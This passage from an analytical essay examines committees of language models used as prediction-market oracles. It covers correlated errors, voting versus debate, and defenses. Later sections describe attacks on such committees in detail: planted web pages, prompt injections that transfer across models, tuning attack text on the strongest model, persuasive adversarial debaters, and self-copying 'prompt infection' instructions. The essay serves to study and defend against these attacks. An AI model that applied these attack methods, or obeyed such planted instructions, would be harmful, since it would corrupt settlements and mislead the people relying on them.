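All these guarantees depend on f, the limit on the number of faulty members. That limit makes sense when an attacker has to bribe operators or break into their machines one at a time. But planting a page takes the same work whether one member reads it or all of them do. If all five members of a 4-of-5 committee find the page and believe it, the committee returns a false verdict with a valid signature, even though no member is faulty in the Byzantine sense.

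Supra recognized a version of this problem in 2023. In its example, 25 of 51 nodes are already faulty. If one honest node takes its price from a single bad source, it behaves like a faulty node too, which gives the faulty nodes a majority of 26. By the same reasoning, every model that accepts a planted page as true counts towards f. The limit must therefore cover every model the page might fool, and no threshold is high enough if the page fools the whole committee.

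For prices, Supra made each node read several sources. To withstand f bad sources, a node reads at least 2f + 1 and takes their median, and sources are assigned to nodes at random. The method works because the operator chooses the exchanges, and an attacker can't easily add one to the list. On the open web, an attacker can publish any number of sources, so the number of bad ones has no fixed limit. A list of trusted sites would restore the limit but reduce coverage, as described earlier.

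Supra Research discusses attacks on agents and committees in section 7.5 of its 2025 paper. It acknowledges misinformation campaigns and data poisoning, such as bots distorting the social media posts on which a market depends. Its defenses are random committees, monitoring of each agent's behavior, penalties for suspicious agents, and systems that look for anomalies in the evidence. It concedes that advanced attacks on the way the system compares text answers remain a concern, and calls for more research.

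Random assignment is a good defense against bribery, but an attacker who plants a misleading web page doesn't need to know which agents will read it. Suppose the page would fool 80% of the agents in the pool. A random committee of five with a threshold of four would then return the false verdict about 74% of the time. At 20%, the figure falls to 0.7%. The protection comes from differences in how the agents react to the page, so drawing them at random from a pool of similar models adds little. Supra Research recommends using different models and data sources, which addresses this problem more directly, but it offers no measurements of how much they help.

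Monitoring the agents could even make matters worse, because an agent's reputation depends partly on how often it agrees with the final consensus. If a planted page fools four members out of five, the one that correctly rejects it looks anomalous and may lose reputation. A successful challenge could put this right, but the new committee might find the same page. Over time, agents would have a reason to predict what the others will say rather than find out what happened.

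During the debate between agents, one with contrary evidence might expose a forgery that the others had accepted. But an agent that has accepted the forgery can also repeat its claim to members whose own searches never found the page. The adversarial simulators are meant to catch such claims, and they are probably the design's most useful defense against a planted page. Supra Research doesn't give them a veto, so the other members could outvote them, but a veto would give an attacker an easy way to block verdicts.

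The remaining defense, searching the evidence for anomalies, is the only one in section 7.5 that deals with the page itself. Supra Research says systems that do this "can be deployed" but doesn't specify how they would work. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested mostly failed once attackers adapted to them.

Supra's emphasis on speed doesn't help either. A verdict within seconds is useful when a lending platform has to react to a falling price, but bets on a trade agreement rarely need one. The false advance on the Myrnohrad map disappeared within about a day, and an oracle that settled the bet in tens of seconds could have paid out long before then.

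## A test of a three-model committee on 1,189 settled questions

Supra and Chaos Labs published voting rules but no error rates. Kota's study, a Yale paper from May 2026, gives error rates for a committee of three models. The models answered 1,189 Yes or No questions whose outcomes were already known. In one run they voted independently, and in another they debated before voting. Nobody tried to deceive them, so the results show how often such a committee fails without an attack.

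### The experiment

The questions come from KalshiBench, a collection of settled markets from Kalshi, a US prediction market whose staff decide outcomes. Some are variants of a single market, such as whether different companies went public, so the 1,189 questions cover only 703 markets.

Two of the members were DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The third came from OpenAI, but it is unclear which model it was because the methods section lists GPT-5 nano and the results tables list GPT-4o. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards.

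Every member received the same evidence packet and returned Yes or No, a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasoning. Kota combined the independent answers in two ways. The first was a plain majority, which needs two votes of three. The second weighted each answer by the member's stated confidence, so one high-confidence answer could outweigh two low-confidence ones. In the debate run, each member answered, read the other two members' anonymous answers and reasoning, and answered again. The majority of the second answers was the verdict.

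| Method | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% | 966 |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% | 979 |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% | 980 |
| Plain majority | 82.93% | 986 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.43% | 992 |
| Debate | 76.11% | 905 |

The best voting rule answered 12 more questions correctly than the best single model. Kota concludes that this improvement is statistically significant, but the published tests compare the voting rules only with each other and with debate. The paper's other figures, checked roughly, imply that DeepSeek was outvoted on 44 questions, and that the majority was right on 25 of them and DeepSeek on 19. Weighting by confidence changed the majority's answer on eight questions. Depending on which eight they were, chance would produce a gap of this size about 7% to 13% of the time. The gain may be real, but it is small and the study does not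 establish it.

The benefit of voting also varied by subject. The weighted vote beat the best single model by 3.2 percentage points on politics but scored lower on elections, 91.3% against 95.0%, because two wrong members sometimes outvoted a correct one.

### What independent errors would have given

The usual argument for a committee is the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem's conditions: an odd number of voters, two possible answers, and voters who are equally reliable, better than chance and independent of one another. Under these conditions, the majority is more reliable than any one voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

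A majority of three is right if all three voters are right or exactly two are. If each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Kota's three models were each right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 91% of the time (0.551 for all three being right plus 0.363 for exactly two). The committee would then have answered about 1,087 of the 1,189 questions correctly, roughly 100 more than it did.

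Most of the missing answers are to questions that every member got wrong. If the members' errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on (1 − p)³ of the questions, or about seven, but Kota's members were all wrong on about 114.

To measure this overlap, Kota scored each answer 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, then computed the correlation between each pair of members' scores. A correlation of 0 means two members' errors coincide only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they err on exactly the same questions. The OpenAI model's errors had a correlation of 0.529 with Llama's and 0.580 with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek and Llama had the most correlated errors, at 0.689. Llama was wrong on about 19% of all questions, but on 77.0% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong.

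A standard formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to panels of models. For n members with an average error correlation of r,

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

Kota's average correlation is about 0.60, so the three members were worth about 1.4 independent votes (3 ÷ 2.2). This figure measures how much separate information the votes contain, but it is not enough to predict the majority's accuracy.

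Adding more models of the same kind would not have helped much. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that correlated errors put a floor under a committee's error rate, however many members it has. The proof assumes that a hidden factor makes some questions harder for every member. With Kota's accuracy and correlations, the floor is about 16%.

The members' errors overlap partly because all three read the same packet of sources. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of Saturday Night Live in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten retrieved sources mentioned it, and all three members answered No. Better searching would remedy such failures, and giving each member separate evidence might too.

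In other cases, the packet contained the relevant facts and the members interpreted them the same way. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion. All three members noticed this but answered No because no source explicitly said that the bill had become law.

Kota gives four worked examples of errors that all the committee members shared. In each one, the models answered No when the correct answer was Yes. Four examples prove little, but they suggest that these models treated missing confirmation as evidence that nothing had happened. That caution would help protect an AI oracle, but an attacker could overcome it by planting a page that supplies the missing confirmation.

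### Correlated errors in other models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same problem in more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The effect is worse on a Yes or No market than on multiple choice, because two members that are both wrong always vote for the same answer.

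Kohli's nine models came from seven families and judged how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. Together, the models were worth only about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kota's unanimous answers were wrong 11.7% of the time.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors still overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on the main test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. Using models from different companies made little difference, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three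 Gemini models.

Mixing strong and weak models lowered the correlation further, to an average of 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies were still more accurate, at 93.3%. On a second test, about the safety of answers, the mixed group was the most accurate. Adding open-weight models also carries a risk, because they have generally been easier to hijack with hidden instructions.

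A low correlation between votes doesn't prove that a committee is safe either. Hossain and colleagues relabeled some examples so that the errors fell on one group of models that shared a bias. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the committee look more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable. An attack that worked on only some of the members could produce the same pattern.

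A committee doesn't always beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges, worth about 2.6 independent votes, that outperformed every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly 98.4% of the time, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and outvoted the correct ones. An operator can't know in advance which model will be best, though, so a committee still protects against picking a poor one.

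### What went wrong in the debate run

Debate gave 81 fewer correct answers than a majority of independent votes. Kota blames "persuasive error propagation", in which a confident member with the wrong answer persuades a member with the right answer to switch. The paper contrasts this with earlier research on arithmetic, where debate raised accuracy from about 70% to 95%. Models can check each other's arithmetic step by step, which they can't do with readings of ambiguous news.

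The explanation does not fit Kota's numbers, though it is plausible in general. The members changed only 88 of their 3,567 individual answers after reading each other's arguments. They changed 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two correct answers.

The damage was there before the debate started. Each model's starting score follows from its final score and its revisions:

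| Model | Correct in independent run | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 979 | 894 | 884 |
| DeepSeek | 980 | 906 | 912 |
| Llama | 966 | 906 | 908 |

All three models did much worse in the first round of the debate run than in the independent run, though at that point none had seen another's answer. In the debate run, the models agreed from the start on 1,002 questions and were right on 80.24% of them. In the independent run, they agreed on 978 questions and were right on 88.34%. They therefore made about 198 unanimous errors in the debate run and 114 in the independent run. The difference of 84 accounts for the whole gap between the runs.

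Kota's methods section describes the first round as identical to the independent run, but the prompts in the appendix differ. The independent prompt told members to decide based on the provided evidence. The debate prompt told them to use "only" that evidence, described it as coming from reputable sources, and asked for detailed step-by-step reasoning.

The word "only" may have made the members even less willing to infer an outcome that no source stated outright. Asking for longer reasoning may also have lowered accuracy. When Kohli asked nine models to reason step by step, the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2% and the average error correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456. But Kota did not test the prompts separately, so the cause remains unknown. The conflicting names leave open whether the OpenAI model changed between the runs, but such a change could not explain why DeepSeek and Llama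 also did worse. Running the first-round debate prompt without debate would help identify the cause.

Describing the sources as reputable would be a bad idea in a live oracle, whatever its effect in this test. An operator who searches the open web can't guarantee that the results are reputable, and a model told that they are may be less likely to reject a planted page.

Few answers changed in the second round, probably because the prompt told members to keep their answer unless they could identify either evidence they had missed or a specific error in their own reasoning. The study is therefore a weak test of debate, and its 76.11% result should not count as evidence that debate makes oracles less accurate.

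Other research gives better reasons for caution. *Debate or Vote* (2025) tracked small models over five rounds and found that their average accuracy mostly stayed flat or fell. On a formal logic test, one model's accuracy dropped from 49% to 40%. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that when three copies of a small model disagreed at first, the correct one adopted a wrong answer from the others in 35% to 40% of cases. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate improved little on the first majority vote and consistently made unanimous wrong answers more common.

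That last effect matters most for an oracle, because its operator may treat a unanimous answer as safe to pay out on. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) argues that a single round of debate can remove the disagreement that later checks rely on. Independent voting is therefore still the better default, though Kota's comparison doesn't prove it.

### Escalation and abstention

Voting barely improved the committee's accuracy, but it showed which answers to doubt. Kota sorted the answers from the independent run by whether the members agreed and whether their average confidence was above the median of 0.91.

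| Votes | Confidence | Questions | Accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | High | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
| Unanimous | Low | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
| Split | High | 46 | 56.52% | 20 |
| Split | Low | 165 | 58.18% | 69 |

When the members split two to one, the majority was right only slightly more than half the time. Confidence made no useful difference on those questions, but it mattered a great deal when the members agreed.

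An operator could use these groups to decide which questions to escalate to human judges. If the committee settled only the unanimous, high-confidence questions, it would handle 47% of the total and get about 12 wrong, leaving 626 for people to settle. If it settled every unanimous question, it would leave only 211 for people but get about 114 wrong. The first policy is clearly preferable for a market with large sums at stake.

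The 97.87% figure is probably somewhat optimistic for new questions. Kota chose the confidence cutoff and measured its accuracy on the same data, and a different set of models might use the confidence scale differently. The figure is also an average over many subjects. On questions about companies, the committee was wrong on 21 of 50, and its members disagreed on ten. Even if all ten of those answers were wrong, at least 11 of the 40 unanimous answers were wrong too, which is more than a quarter. An operator should check the committee's error rate on each type of question before letting it settle questions of that type alone.

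*Unanimity Without Persuasion* cites an experiment that suggests another model would be a poor substitute for the human judges. A model read the full record of a debate and could overturn the majority, but only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, so it did more harm than good. People are slower and cost more, but they can look for evidence that the packet lacks.

Kota also proposes letting members abstain. In the experiment they had to choose Yes or No even if the sources contained nothing useful, as with the question about Glen Powell. If a member could have reported insufficient evidence, such a question might have gone to human judges instead of getting a confident wrong answer. If two members abstained and the third voted Yes, the system would escalate the question rather than act on one vote. UMA's bot already has a similar option, the answer "Too Early".

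Kota did not test abstention. Its benefit would depend on the members recognizing when evidence is missing. In the Medicaid example, they noticed the missing evidence and treated it as a reason to answer No. Abstention would also make it easier to block a verdict, because an attacker would only have to make the evidence look unclear.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Kota suggests that a split vote might also reveal an attack. If a planted page convinces two members but not the third, the system sends the question to human judges instead of paying out. But a page that fools all three members produces a unanimous verdict, which looks the same as a correct one.

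Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out how much a unanimous vote should reassure an observer. If n independent members are each right with probability p, a unanimous answer is right with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ⁿ).

For three members at 82%, that is about 99%. Kota's figure was 88%, without an attacker.

How well the alarm works against a planted page depends on how similarly the members react to it. Suppose that the correct answer is No, that every member would give it without the page, and that the page fools each member with probability q. If the members react independently, the page fools all three with probability q³ and splits them with probability 3q(1 − q). To model similar reactions, suppose instead that all three react identically 60% of the time and independently otherwise, which gives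 a correlation of 0.6.

| Chance of fooling each member | All fooled, independent | Split, independent | All fooled, correlated | Split, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 48% | 12% | 19% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% | 35% | 30% |
| 80% | 51% | 48% | 68% | 19% |

If the members react independently, a page that fools each of them 20% of the time fools none of them in about 51% of cases, and when it does fool any, they almost always split. If their reactions have a correlation of 0.6, the same page gets a unanimous false verdict in 12% of cases instead of 0.8%. The 0.6 figure comes from ordinary errors, and the correlation for planted pages might be higher or lower.

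Requiring high confidence as well may not stop a good forgery. Kota's members were probably least confident when the sources were vague or contradictory, but an attacker can write a page that states the outcome plainly and gives a date. On an obscure question, that page could be the clearest evidence in the packet. The resulting wrong answer might therefore fall into the group that was 97.87% accurate when nobody was attacking.

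The confidence-weighted vote got six more answers right than a plain majority in Kota's test, but it creates another risk if the operator does not escalate split votes. Suppose a planted page makes one member 95% confident in Yes, while the other two answer No with 45% confidence each. If the system adds up the confidence scores, Yes wins by 0.95 to 0.90, so the attacker needs to fool only one of the three members.

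Kota lists adversarial evidence as a limitation of the study and proposes an experiment to address it, which has not been carried out. Researchers would insert invented documents into the evidence packets at varying rates and measure how much accuracy each design lost. They would also check whether disagreement between members revealed the planted documents. Kota expects a false source to directly affect a majority vote among independent members, whereas in a debate it might first convince one member and then spread through that member's arguments.

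The experiment should take fairly little work to run, since Kota saved the packets and published the code. Overall accuracy would be an incomplete measure, because it treats a split vote that goes to human judges the same as a verdict that triggers a payment. The researchers should also report how often a planted document produced a false answer that was unanimous and confident, because under Kota's stricter policy only those false answers would be paid out without human review.

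## Attacks that work on several models at once

Kota measured how often three models make the same mistake when nobody interferes. An attacker can try to cause such mistakes by writing text that misleads every member of a committee. An attack transfers if it is built against one model and also succeeds against another. In most experiments attacks transfer fairly often, though the rate depends heavily on the type of attack and on the model the attacker started with. If they seldom transferred, a mixed committee could resist them well even though its ordinary errors overlap.

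### Optimized strings

Strings that a program tunes against a model, like those Shi and colleagues used on AI judges, are often gibberish. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the same approach to make suffixes that got models to answer requests they would normally refuse, and the same suffixes worked on several models. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), nobody has a way to produce such universal strings just by querying a large, closed commercial model, but an attacker can optimize them on open models and then try them on the commercial one. AI judges have the same weakness. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Raina and colleagues in which short phrases found with small models reliably raised the scores that large judges gave.

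Strings tuned closely to one model can lose most of their effect on another. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) reports that the success rate of one such attack fell from 58.6% to 5.55% when the researchers moved it to Llama 3.1. The attacker had used the original model's gradients, which show how each change to the text would alter the output. The success rate of a method designed to transfer fell only from 71.6% to 44.4%.

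Using models from different families protects some judges but not others. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) tested short strings that make a judge answer Yes when it should answer No. A judge based on Llama 3 gave the wrong answer 99% of the time with strings from its own family and 30% with strings from other families. For a judge based on Qwen3, the figures were 99% and 98%. Training the Llama judge on strings from its own family stopped those strings completely, but strings from other families still worked 32% of the time. An operator who tests a committee member with strings from only one model family could therefore badly overestimate its resistance.

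### Instructions in plain language

Injections that people write in ordinary language usually transfer better, especially if they have already beaten a resistant model. In the largest test, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public competition on Gray Swan's platform. The 464 participants tried to make 13 models take harmful actions, in most cases without the model revealing this in its reply to the user. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful injections on all 13 models and two others.

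| Model that the injection first beat | Success when rerun on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Claude Opus 4.5, above 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Opus was the most resistant model in the competition, so an injection that worked on it had a good chance of working on any other model. Qwen was one of the least resistant, and injections that worked on it had almost no chance of working on Opus. Injections did not always work again when rerun on the same model. Reruns on the Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time, so some of the injections that worked on Opus were probably about as reliable on other companies' models as on Opus itself.

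However, only 44 injections in the rerun came from Opus. Contestants could also adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on another, which Dziemian and colleagues warn may inflate the transfer rates. And they could see the agent's whole conversation before writing their text, which an attacker of a live system usually can't.

Two other studies found the same asymmetry. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on other models 82.5% of the time on average, while those that succeeded on weaker models transferred less well. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) had models refine hidden instructions aimed at AI paper reviewers. Instructions refined against GPT-5 raised GPT-5's review scores by 2.23 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.19 and DeepSeek's by 2.72. Instructions refined against DeepSeek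 raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15. DeepSeek already gave very high scores to papers containing the first version of the instructions, so the refinement stopped after 1.1 rounds on average and produced only short, blunt commands.

An attacker who knows which models are on a committee should therefore test the adversarial text on the most resistant one, because text that works on that model will probably work on most of the others.

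Some injections still depend on details of one system. In tests on coding assistants, *QueryIPI* (2025) reports that an attack's success rate on one product fell from 85% to almost zero when the researchers changed the underlying model. The paper's explanation is that the product ran all its tool descriptions together in one line, and the attack relied on how the original model read that line. The average success rate across all the products and models tested was 26%.

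### False documents

A false news report leads any competent reader who trusts it to the conclusion the attacker wants. It doesn't need to exploit a flaw in any particular model, so it should transfer between models at least as well as a hidden instruction. The PoisonedRAG passages fit this expectation, since GPT-4 wrote them all and they worked about as well on PaLM 2 as on GPT-4.

Chen and colleagues found that models differ in how readily they rely on a page. But an average attack success rate for each model doesn't show whether the same pages misled several models, and a committee's vote depends on that overlap. An attacker needs several kinds of page if one model is misled by fake institutions and another by fake forum posts, but only one set if the same few well-made pages mislead them all.

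### A test on committees of judges

In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested attacks on single judges and committees. The judges scored or compared texts, and an attack counted as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. The strongest attack repeatedly revised its text based on a judge's responses.

This attack succeeded in 58.3% of transfers between open models. It succeeded in 35.2% of transfers from open models to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were more resistant, and in 52.1% of transfers from those two models to open ones.

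Maloyan later reported the committee results in a doctoral thesis. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B alone, 39.4% against a committee of three models, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven (Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*). The drop looks large partly because Gemma was the most vulnerable model. The attack succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude 3 Opus alone, so a committee of three did little better than one good model, but a committee of seven cut that rate by more than half.

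The reported 26.8% success rate against a committee of five is lower than the published transfer rates would suggest. Suppose the committee consisted of the five judges named in the 2025 paper, the attacker built the text on Gemma-3-4B, and the other four judges reacted independently. The attack would succeed on Gemma 73.8% of the time, and in 64% of those cases it would also succeed on at least two of the others. The majority would then give the wrong answer at least 47% of the time (0.738 × 0.64). The committees may have included stronger models, since a committee of seven must have had members beyond those five, or the researchers may have counted success differently for committees.

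Maloyan hypothesizes that models with different architectures make less correlated errors, and describes the comparison with single-family committees as preliminary. An attacker could also tune the text to change the majority's verdict instead of one member's, which would probably raise the success rate.

### How shared failure limits a threshold

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A committee has five members, and four must agree. A planted page sways each member with probability q = 0.3. If the members react independently, the chance that at least four give the attacker's answer is

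5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 3.1%.

Now suppose that in a fraction s of cases the members all fall or all stand together, and that they react independently in the rest. If B is the result for independent members, the attack succeeds with probability

P = s × q + (1 − s) × B.

With s = 0.5, this gives 0.15 + 0.015, or 16.5%. Requiring all five members to agree reduces B from 3.1% to 0.2% but lowers P only to 15.1%.

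| Cases in which members react together (s) | Attack succeeds, 4 of 5 | Attack succeeds, 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 25% | 9.8% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 16.5% | 15.1% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

The attack's success rate cannot fall below s × q, the shared fraction times the single-member rate. Adding members or raising the threshold changes only the second part of the formula, while making each member harder to fool lowers both parts. If q falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and s stays at 0.5, the 4-of-5 committee gives a wrong verdict 7.6% of the time, about half as often as a committee that requires unanimity does when q is 0.3.

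The difference can determine whether an attack is profitable. In the earlier trade-deal example, the attacker spent $10,000 for a chance at $200,000. On average, he would lose about $3,800 against independent members but gain about $23,000 with s = 0.5.

Real members differ in strength, and the transfer experiments suggest that attacks that beat the strongest model also beat nearly all the others. Within 15 attempts, attackers hijacked the three models from Gray Swan's tracker 2.3%, 64.7% and 94.3% of the time. If every attack that beat a stronger model also beat the weaker ones, a two-of-three vote would fail 64.7% of the time and a unanimous vote 2.3%. Under unanimity, the committee would be as safe as its strongest member, and the two weaker models would only add more ways to block a verdict.

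Independence also helps less if the attacker can test pages in advance. Suppose he has copies of all five models and writes 100 different pages, and each model always reacts to a given page in the same way. If the models are fully independent, each page has a 3.1% chance of swaying at least four of them, so he has about a 96% chance of finding at least one page that does, and he can publish only that one. He would need more attempts in practice, because real pages would resemble one another and real models vary from run to run. Even so, the fraction s in a live attack depends on the attacker's effort as well as on the models.

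### A persuasive dissenter

So far the members have read the attacker's text separately. If they also read one another's arguments, reaching one of them may be enough.

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) had three agents debate over three rounds. They gave one agent a wrong answer, told it to persuade the others, and reminded it after each round not to change its mind. The other two answered honestly, and a majority vote decided the outcome. The questions came from tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.

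With GPT-3.5, the accuracy of the majority vote fell by 20 to 30 percentage points between the first and last rounds. With three small open models, it fell by 9 to 25 points. GPT-4o resisted much better. Its accuracy rose on two tests and fell by about 6 points on the other two. On all four tests, the honest agents agreed with the dissenter less at the end than at the start.

Extending the debate to nine rounds did not help, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Adding agents, up to six in total, raised overall accuracy, but accuracy still dropped from round to round by about the same proportion. Warning the honest agents about a possible adversary helped with most models but not all.

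An AI oracle's committee might do better than these agents, because a member fooled by a planted page hasn't been instructed to defend it and might change its answer in response to a good objection. But the committee might also do worse, because that member can cite the page as evidence, and the others can't check it against what they learned in training, as the agents in the experiment could with a medical question.

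Later work suggests that a lone dissenter has little influence on a correct majority of newer models. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), which used logic problems and no attacker, agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. They were far worse at escaping a wrong consensus. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 3.6%. Debate might therefore protect a committee when a page has fooled one member in five, but when it has fooled three or four, debate might remove the last dissenting votes, just when a 4-of-5 threshold most depends on them.

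Some of the measured influence may come from speaking order. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports mixed effects from one misinformed agent among three. In the paper's main debates, the misinformed agent always spoke last, which accounted for much of its apparent success. An operator who allows debate can at least shuffle the speaking order.

Mixing architectures doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *SLMJury*, the best debate between different small models reached 84.52% accuracy, below the 87.81% its strongest member reached alone, because weaker agents sometimes persuaded the stronger one to abandon a correct judgment.

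### Instructions that agents copy to one another

An attacker can also try to make the committee's members pass a hidden instruction to each other. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested this on chains of agents in which the first reads an outside document and the rest refine its output. The planted text instructed the first agent to carry out the attacker's task and to repeat the text in its output. The next agent then read the instructions in that output and did the same.

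When every agent could see the full message history, self-copying instructions succeeded about 14% more often with GPT-4o than instructions that did not copy themselves, and about three times as often with GPT-3.5. This comparison covers scams, malicious links and altered content, the goals closest to a false verdict. When agents saw only part of the history, the success rate was about 20% lower, because a single agent that ignored the instructions stopped them from spreading further. Instructions that did not copy themselves rarely got past the second agent.

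Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the instructions reached every agent in under five turns on average with a population of ten, and in about eleven with a population of 50. The infection died out unless the text also made agents rate it as an important memory, so that they would recall it later.

The chain of agents in Chaos Labs' Edge oracle and the debates in Supra's design would both let copied instructions pass between members. In a chain, one resistant model can stop the attack, so diversity could help even if most members are weak. An operator can also restrict what members pass on, such as to a Yes or No, a date and the address of a source, which leaves little room for instructions.

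Lee and Tiwari tried labeling each message as the work of another agent. Combining the label with existing defenses greatly reduced the spread, though neither was enough alone. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 routes of attack on a system of six agents, and four changes to the system's design cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Committee members that vote independently and exchange no messages avoid this kind of spread altogether.

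### Which differences between members help

The members of a committee can differ in their developer, training data, prompts or search engine. Most of the evidence concerns the choice of model.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared several ways of reducing shared failures, with no attacker involved. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. Combining different models reduced shared failures most, varying the programming language had a moderate effect, and varying the prompt style made almost no difference. Even with different models, majority voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given, and no combination beat the best single model. The result is a reason to doubt that five differently worded prompts to one model make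 a useful committee, although code is very different from news reports.

Models from different developers can still be similar. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes derive their models from the same base, and evaluate them on the same tests. It also argues that mixed groups remain exposed to attacks that transfer between models and to poisoned data that all the members share.

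Measuring the similarity between two models directly might predict whether an attack transfers better than knowing which company made them. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the first model and if the two models had similar internal representations of text. When they trained one model on another's answers to harmless prompts, attacks built on this copy transferred better to the original. An oracle that publishes its members' answers and reasoning for auditing would give an attacker material to build such a copy. These results concern jailbreaks, though, and may not hold for false documents.

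The effect of different training data is harder to isolate, because developers rarely disclose what they use. Using different search engines could prevent some members from retrieving a planted page, but none of these transfer experiments tested that, because the researchers gave the attacker's text directly to each model.

A search of preprints on arXiv turned up no 2026 experiment of the kind Kota proposed, with evidence planted in front of an oracle committee, though one may exist elsewhere. An operator could run a version of it privately by giving planted documents to each member separately and recording who falls for what. If each of two members falls with probability q and both fall together with probability b, the shared fraction in the illustrative model is

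s = (b − q²) ÷ (q − q²).

With q = 0.3, s would be 0 if 9% of the documents fooled both members, and 0.5 if 19.5% did. The estimate would be too low if real attackers wrote better pages than the operator did.

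## Splitting the evidence among readers

In the transfer experiments, every model read the attacker's text. An operator can prevent that by controlling what each committee member reads. If a planted page reaches only one member, it can change only one vote, however persuasive it is and however alike the models are. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build a defense called RobustRAG, described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. They present it as the first defense against planted passages with a mathematical guarantee. RobustRAG uses a single model, but the same reasoning applies to a committee.

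### Answering from one passage at a time

An ordinary retrieval system that finds ten passages puts them all into one prompt. A planted passage can then affect how the model reads the other nine, for instance by stating that earlier reports are out of date. RobustRAG instead runs the model ten times, each time with the question and one passage, so a planted passage can spoil only one of the ten answers. If a passage doesn't help answer the question, the model replies "I don't know" and the system drops that reply.

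The system then combines the answers with a method that depends on the kind of answer. For multiple-choice questions, it counts votes, as an oracle would in a Yes or No market.

Votes are harder to count when answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords and counts how many answers contain each one, so repeating a keyword within one answer has no effect. The system discards rare keywords, then asks the model for a final answer based on the remaining keywords, without showing it any passages.

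For longer texts, it can combine the answers word by word as the model writes them. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the system adds up each word's probabilities. A passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. If the leading word isn't far enough ahead, the system uses the word the model would have chosen without the passages.

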